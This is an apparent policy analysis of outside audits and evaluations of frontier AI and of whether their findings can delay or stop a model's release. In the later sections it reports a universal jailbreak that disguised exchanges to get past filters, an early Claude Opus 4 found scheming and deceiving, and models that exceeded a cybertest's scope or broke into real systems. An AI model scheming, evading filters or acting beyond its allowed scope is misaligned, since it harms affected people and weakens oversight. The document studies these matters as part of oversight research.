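In 2011 Facebook agreed to settle charges by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, that it had misled users about privacy. The settlement required a comprehensive privacy programme and an outside audit every two years until 2031, with penalties of up to $16,000 per violation, according to Privacy International's *Facebook reaches consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission*. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to do the audits.

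PwC's report on the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness". PwC based this opinion on the privacy programme as described in "Management's Assertion", according to the report's text quoted in Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook*. PwC therefore assessed whether the controls Facebook had described were working.

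Meanwhile, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users. Much of it came from a researcher's personality quiz, which also collected information about quiz-takers' friends. EPIC, an American privacy group, says the data was collected between 2014 and 2016, so the collection overlapped with two of PwC's assessments. Facebook knew about the misuse before PwC finished its 2017 report, though it is unclear whether Facebook told PwC.

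The FTC did not catch the problem either. A 2015 letter released by EPIC (2018) shows that after an earlier assessment, FTC staff had to ask how far it covered companies Facebook had bought. EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order* records that the FTC did not charge Facebook with violating the order between 2012 and 2018, despite numerous complaints. The public learned what was in the 2017 assessment only after EPIC requested a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Nextgov's *FTC's Facebook Audit Didn't Catch Cambridge Analytica Leaks* (2018).

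PwC's next assessment, after the scandal, was much harsher. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* reports that the assessment criticised, among other things, how Facebook managed employees' privacy training. The auditor and client were the same, but the FTC was now investigating and PwC knew that people would read its report closely. New facts may also partly explain the change. Gujarat's pollution auditors similarly became more accurate once they expected someone to check their work.

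MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) reported criticism that the FTC let companies choose the terms of their own oversight. That July, the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and rewrote the assessment rules. The FTC must now approve the assessor and can remove it. The assessor has to gather and test evidence itself and cannot rely mainly on statements by management.

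### How the predictions fared

| Prediction | Hiring audits | Platform audits | Facebook assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all opinions are clean. | Mostly held, though employers may not have published bad results. | Failed overall, but auditors rarely gave negative conclusions on systemic risk. | Held until the scandal. |
| Findings concern process more than products. | Failed, because the law requires a measurement. | Held for systemic risk, but less so for more specific duties. | Held. |
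| Reports use similar wording. | Unclear, because the law itself fixes much of the content. | Partly held. Several firms used the same disclaimers, but their methods varied. | Untestable with one auditor. |
| General audit firms win most of the work. | Probably failed, since specialist firms sell these audits. | Held. | Held. |
| Unscripted testing declines. | No evidence. | Probably failed. Outside researchers kept testing X, and the Commission used their results. | No evidence. |
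| No company delays a product. | No known delay. | No known delay due to an audit. | No known delay. |

The theory fit best where auditors had to judge a company's general system for managing risk, and worst where the law required them to measure something specific. The Illinois audit is in the first group because its auditor will check whether a developer follows its own framework, much as PwC checked whether Facebook's controls matched management's description. The EU code's external evaluations are closer to the second group because they require testing the model, although the law does not set a formula for measuring dangerous capabilities the way New York's law does for bias.

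It also mattered who decided whether the law applied. The Commission publishes a list of the platforms it has designated, so everyone knows which audits to expect, whereas New York's employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. The Illinois Act covers so few companies that the attorney general should easily notice if one has no audit. The EU code's exemption for "similarly safe" models leaves more of the decision to the developer, but the AI Office sees the developer's reasons.

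The systems differed most in what the regulator could do without the auditor. The Commission could time X's search tool, read outside studies and fine a company whose audit was favourable or missing. New York's agency overlooked most of the possible breaches, and the FTC acted only after press reports about Cambridge Analytica. For frontier AI, the EU also has the legal powers to act without an auditor, though its evaluation unit is small. Illinois has not given any agency the job of testing models.

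None of these regimes closely matches frontier AI. Hiring software makes thousands of similar decisions that an auditor can count, and anyone can order a toy from Temu and test it. A dangerous capability may stay hidden until someone uses it, and regulators cannot wait for a catastrophe to reveal a bad audit, as they waited for a scandal at Facebook. These audits also examine products already in use, so they provide little evidence about how well checks before release would work. However, a frontier model is easier to retest than a privacy programme.

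OpenAI's first audit under the EU's Digital Services Act will provide a closer comparison. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that it must meet the additional duties by the end of December. The audit will therefore probably appear in late 2027 or early 2028, around when Illinois's audit duty begins. It will cover risks such as illegal content and harm to minors, not whether OpenAI should release its next model. But it will show which kind of auditor a frontier developer chooses when the law lets it choose freely, and whether it keeps that auditor after a negative opinion.

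## Whether a finding can change or stop a release

Neither American nor British law currently requires a frontier developer to answer an outside evaluator's warning before it releases a model. An evaluator that is hard to replace, has deep access and is free to publish may still find something dangerous and see the launch go ahead on schedule. Supporters of mandates expect a legal duty to change this, while critics expect it to produce more correspondence without affecting launches. The best starting point is how developers have responded to warnings when the law did not require them to.

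### What became of 179 serious findings

Casper, Singh and colleagues compiled that record for the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026). They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations released between March 2023 and August 2026.

The researchers classified 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning that each was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer that might reveal a credible safety hazard. They based their definition of a hazard on the developers' own public safety frameworks, so a company could not easily object that it had never considered the danger important. Of the 211 findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk set in advance.

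They then searched the public record for each company's response. They counted a response only if the company had documented a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

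The 86% measures documentation, not the share of warnings that companies ignored. A developer may fix a weakness without crediting whoever found it, or remove it by accident when training the next model. It can also have a good reason to withhold details, since a precise account of how it repaired a filter against biological weapons might show attackers where to try next.

Even when a company describes its changes, it is often unclear what prompted each one. On 31 August 2026, Anthropic listed improvements it had made over the previous month. It was responding both to AISI's report on Claude Mythos 5 and to three incidents it had disclosed itself, so an outsider would have to guess which finding led to which change.

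Simple arithmetic shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose companies responded to a share *r* of the 179 findings and documented a share *d* of those responses. The study tells us only the product:

*r* × *d* = 25/179 ≈ 0.14

Companies responded to about 28% of the findings if they document half of their responses, and to about 70% if they document one in five. The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way that outsiders can attribute and verify.

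The sample also includes only published findings. It leaves out private warnings from evaluators that developers acted on before launch, which would make companies look better, and warnings that developers kept secret, which would make them look worse.

The study also cannot show what effect a mandate would have. The European Commission gained its power to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models only in the last month of the study period, and no American audit requirement had taken effect, so the study includes no findings that developers were legally required to answer. A law could also raise the documented response rate without making anyone safer. If companies actually respond to 70% of findings, and a new law raises the share of those responses they document from 20% to 90%, the documented rate will rise from 14% to 63% with no change in the models. Anyone who repeats the study after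 the new laws take effect should retest some of the models as well as count the responses.

### A critical review that needed no answer

A company can leave criticism of its reasoning unanswered even more easily than a flaw in its model. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined whether Anthropic had good grounds for its view of misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had recently raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

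METR's best guess was that the "low" risk rating was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This is a serious criticism, because a rating that depends on limited capabilities will stop being valid as models improve. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

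The review was fairly light, and METR based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say they made minor edits after hearing from the company but did not change their conclusions. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing a harsh review to be published. However, no law required the company to respond, and it does not appear to have published a reply.

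Any reply would have come too late for two major releases. The review, published on 20 October, covered Anthropic's models as of mid-July, and the company had already released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report, in May, had a more visible effect. METR found the report's evidence inadequate and accepted its conclusion only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. It published both an original and an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response to the criticism. Customers were already using the model that the report covered.

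### Findings that changed something

Developers sometimes change their safeguards because of an outside finding. Anthropic's 2025 post on its work with the British and American government institutes describes one of the clearest cases. Government testers had devised a "universal jailbreak", a method of getting past a model's safeguards that works for many different harmful requests. It disguised the exchanges so that Anthropic's filters missed them. Anthropic wrote that it restructured its safeguards in response, rather than just blocking that one method. The Belfer Center researchers were looking for this kind of specific, attributed response.

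Apollo Research came closer to opposing a release. In 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and found so much scheming and deception that it advised against deploying that version, even inside the company. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, the report that accompanies each new model, and released a later version in which it believed it had largely fixed the problem. But Anthropic's own tests of the early version had found similar behaviour, so it might have made the same decision without Apollo's advice.

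AISI's report of August 2026 probably helped lead Anthropic and OpenAI to slow some of their training, which can cost a developer much more than repairing a filter. Cotra notes that both companies reported doing so to improve safety after the summer's incidents. AISI's report was only one of several pressures, though, and the Hugging Face break-in was the most public. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of AISI's test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic accepted that this incident and its own reflected poor operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in these tests.

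An outside review can have an effect before the reviewer finds anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed in August, while assembling material for METR, that the search had missed some transcripts. They then found a fourth incident, which might have stayed hidden without METR's planned review. The company widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

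There is less evidence of delayed releases. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to critics in which Dario Amodei lists costly steps Anthropic has taken for safety, including delaying Mythos. The Next Web reports that Anthropic also has an internal model it does not plan to release. No outside finding is known to have prompted either decision. None of these cases clearly shows an evaluator delaying a launch that the developer still wanted.

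### Two weeks before launch

To see what the new rules would add, suppose a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion plans to release its next flagship model on 15 June 2028, by which time the Illinois duties on frameworks and audits will both apply. On 1 June, an outside team discovers that a series of innocent-looking requests gets past the model's safeguards and produces detailed help with a biological weapon, and it tells the developer that day. The developer thinks a proper fix will take a month, so launching on time would mean releasing a model it knows is vulnerable.

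A finding made under an ordinary voluntary contract may go no further than the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm a company's results, make its methods more robust and supplement its expertise. The developer still judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may have changed its own rules on when to stop. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complains that its current safety policy drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot provide enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

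After the launch, the evaluator could publish only what its contract allowed. Some contracts have an exit clause, which lets the developer withdraw from publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that such a clause may encourage companies to take part but can leave the public with only a statement that a review took place.

Suppose instead that the developer has signed the EU code and the team is its external evaluator. The developer must take the result into account, and can release the model only if it judges the risk acceptable. That judgment would be hard to justify with a known attack and no fix until July, but the developer could argue that its monitoring would catch anyone who tried the attack. The EU's AI Office might first learn of the problem from the developer's Model Report on launch day. The evaluator's own report could arrive as late as 6 July, five weeks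 after the discovery. The Commission could then test the model itself, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to about $600 million, but people would already have been using the model for three weeks.

The Illinois Act would do very little before the launch. The finding is not a "critical safety incident", because nobody has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer. The Act does set up regular reporting of risk assessments to the state's emergency management agency, normally a summary every three months, but it covers only the risks of a company's internal use of its models. By launch day, the developer must publish a summary of the risk assessments it carried out under its framework and say how far outside evaluators were involved. If the developer also claimed that its safeguards were robust, the attorney general could sue it for making a misleading statement.

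The developer would also break the Illinois Act if its framework promised not to release a model with a known weakness of this kind. An auditor might report the breach in 2029, and the maximum fine for a first violation would be $1 million. But the audit covers only promises in the framework. Calvin accuses Anthropic of writing, alongside its main safety policy, a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends this document too as necessary for flexibility. If a company keeps its strictest promises in a separate policy, the auditor may have no reason to check whether it kept them.

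Under the FRONTIER Act, the effect of a finding depends largely on whether the team works for the developer's IVO. If the IVO reports the problem as a deficiency on 1 June, the Commerce Department receives the full report at the same time. The developer has until 15 June to reply, and the IVO has until 22 June to say whether the reply is good enough. The launch is planned for 15 June, a week before the IVO's deadline, and nothing in this procedure requires the developer to wait for the IVO's opinion.

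The bill's emergency procedure is faster. If the IVO determines on 1 June that the risk is imminent, it must notify the Secretary of Commerce by 4 June. A provisional order on 10 June could block the launch until 25 July, longer than the month the developer needs for its fix. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the order would have to state the conditions for lifting it. If the developer launched anyway on 15 June, penalties of up to $10 million a day could reach $400 million by the time the order expired. But if the Secretary decided not to act, the launch could go ahead.

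A team the developer hired separately from its IVO would have no duty to refer the finding to anyone. The IVO could still come across the result in the company's unredacted assessments, which the bill lets it access, but it would have to look within two weeks.

Under the White House accord, the external auditor would report the attack to the company's independent board committee as evidence that one of the company's controls does not work. Directors could postpone the launch more easily than an outside team could. If they did not postpone it, the accord would not require the company to tell the government, and the company would face no penalty.

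If the US government found the same weakness in its own voluntary review before release, officials would know immediately but would have no authority under the June order to block the model. In September the government gave Protect Democracy 132 pages of records about its unpublished framework for these reviews. Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". Outsiders therefore cannot check what officials are supposed to do with a serious finding.

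### Approval before sale

In all five versions of this example, the model reaches customers unless somebody decides to stop it. In some industries, a product doesn't reach customers unless somebody decides to allow it. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI needs more formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Brundage and colleagues say that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts and food supply chains.

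Only some of these sectors require approval before sale. An American drug company cannot market a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, a new airliner design needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and a nuclear power plant needs an operating licence. Most food products are sold without individual approval, and an auditor's bad opinion on a company's accounts does not stop the company from trading.

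If an FDA reviewer found a serious problem two weeks before a drug company hoped to launch, the agency could refuse approval and list the deficiencies, which the company would have to resolve before it could sell the drug. The company also has to show that the drug should be approved, so the launch is delayed if the agency does nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure, the Secretary of Commerce has to justify keeping a model off the market, so the developer can release it if the Secretary does nothing.

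This system would be difficult to copy for frontier AI, partly because drug regulators can rely on clinical trials, whose methods scientists have refined for decades. Cotra points out that researchers still have no agreed way to test whether a powerful model would resist human control. Training may also have taught models to game existing benchmarks. A regulator that demanded convincing proof of safety might therefore approve no models, but if it settled for less, it might accept whatever tests the developers found convenient.

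The weapons example is easier because one reproducible attack proves that a safeguard can fail, though failing to find one proves little. A law could therefore set a narrower requirement than general approval, forbidding a release while the developer knows of an unfixed attack that reliably defeats its safeguards against biological weapons. An evaluator could invoke this rule without estimating the model's overall risk. The developer and the regulator could still argue about what counts as reliable and whether the model's help was dangerous.

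Review time is another obstacle. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug about ten months after accepting the application. Anthropic went from the Mythos preview to Mythos 5.1 in about five months. With a ten-month review, the preview would have reached the market in early 2027, long after its successor was ready. Such a review would also delay models that turned out to be safe, including those that help defenders find weaknesses in their own software.

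How well a power to approve products works also depends on the agency that holds it. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX airliner in 2017 after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. The EU's AI Office has a small evaluation team, so it would probably face similar pressure to delegate if it had to approve every frontier model before release.

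American transport law also contains a weaker arrangement that might suit AI better at first. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and recommends changes, but it cannot ground an aircraft or order a manufacturer to redesign one. But when it addresses a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The FRONTIER Act does not similarly require the Secretary of Commerce to answer an IVO's referral. Adding that requirement would not take new evaluation science, although 90 days would be far too long for a model due out in two weeks.

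### Assessment, response, referral and power to stop

Whether a law gives findings any force depends on whether it requires an outsider to assess the model before release, requires the developer to respond, requires somebody to tell an authority, and gives that authority the power to stop the release. The table shows which of these four provisions each arrangement contains, with drug approval for comparison.

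| Arrangement | Outside assessment before release | Duty to respond | Referral to an authority | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary contract | Only if the developer agrees | Only if the contract says so | None, and confidentiality terms may forbid it | The developer |
| EU code and AI Act | Required, with exemptions | Take the result into account and explain its effect | Model Report at launch, with some parts up to 15 business days later | The European Commission |
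| Illinois Act | Not required | None | Redacted audit report, perhaps a year later | None based on the finding, only fines for breaches |
| FRONTIER Act | Ongoing IVO review, not tied to a launch | Written reply within 14 days | Immediate for IVO reports, within 72 hours for imminent risks | The Secretary of Commerce, if the risk is imminent |
| White House accord | An auditor checks controls, on no fixed date | The board committee should make sure the company acts | None | The developer's board |
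| US drug approval | Required | Resolve the deficiencies before sale | The authority does the review | The FDA, by withholding approval |

Of these links, a duty to respond is the easiest to create and the easiest to satisfy with paperwork. X, for example, lawfully rejected its auditor's recommendations on systemic risk in a written response. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests a stricter version, in which the company would document and justify its corrective action to both its IVO and the body that oversees IVOs. The IVO would then retest the system to see whether the fix worked and whether it had caused related faults. In the weapons example, a retest would quickly expose a patch that blocked the reported requests but not slightly reworded versions of them.

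The power to stop a release is the most contested point. Anthropic gave Congress a draft bill this autumn that Mowshowitz describes as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some respects and weaker in others. Calvin objected that it seemed to set an "enormously high bar" for the executive branch to block a company's development or deployment of a model. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

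A hypothetical example suggests that this power may matter less than the dispute implies. In it, 100 planned releases each have a serious flaw that the developer could fix. Outside tests before launch reveal 60 of the flaws, and developers voluntarily fix 40 of those. An authority hears about half of the other 20 flaws found in time to act, and acts on half of those, so five more models are fixed or stopped, for a total of 45.

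| Change to the system | Flaws found before launch | Fixed voluntarily | Stopped by the authority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| The authority acts on every case it hears about in time | 60 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Better testing finds more flaws | 84 | 56 | 7 | 63 |
| The threat of an order makes developers fix more | 60 | 52 | 2 | 54 |

These numbers are invented, and other numbers would give a different ranking. If developers voluntarily fixed only a few of the flaws, the authority's willingness to act would matter far more. But its direct effect is limited, because it can stop a release only when somebody has found the flaw in time and the developer has refused to fix it. The threat of an order could achieve more. In Gujarat, the dirtiest factories cut their pollution most when they had reason to fear closure. The threat would lose this effect if the Secretary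 of Commerce never carried it out.

The EU's AI Act and the proposed FRONTIER Act are the two laws with a real power to stop a model, but both tie that power poorly to the launch date. Legislators could improve this with a short standstill, during which a developer that received a serious adverse finding before a launch would have to wait until the evaluator had judged its reply. In the weapons example under the FRONTIER Act, this would move the earliest launch from 15 June to 22 June and give Commerce officials three weeks with the IVO's report before the model came out. The rule would need a deadline for the evaluator and a high threshold for a serious finding, or a dispute over a minor finding could hold up a release. It would also give developers a reason to schedule outside tests earlier, since a finding in April would delay them much less than the same finding in June.
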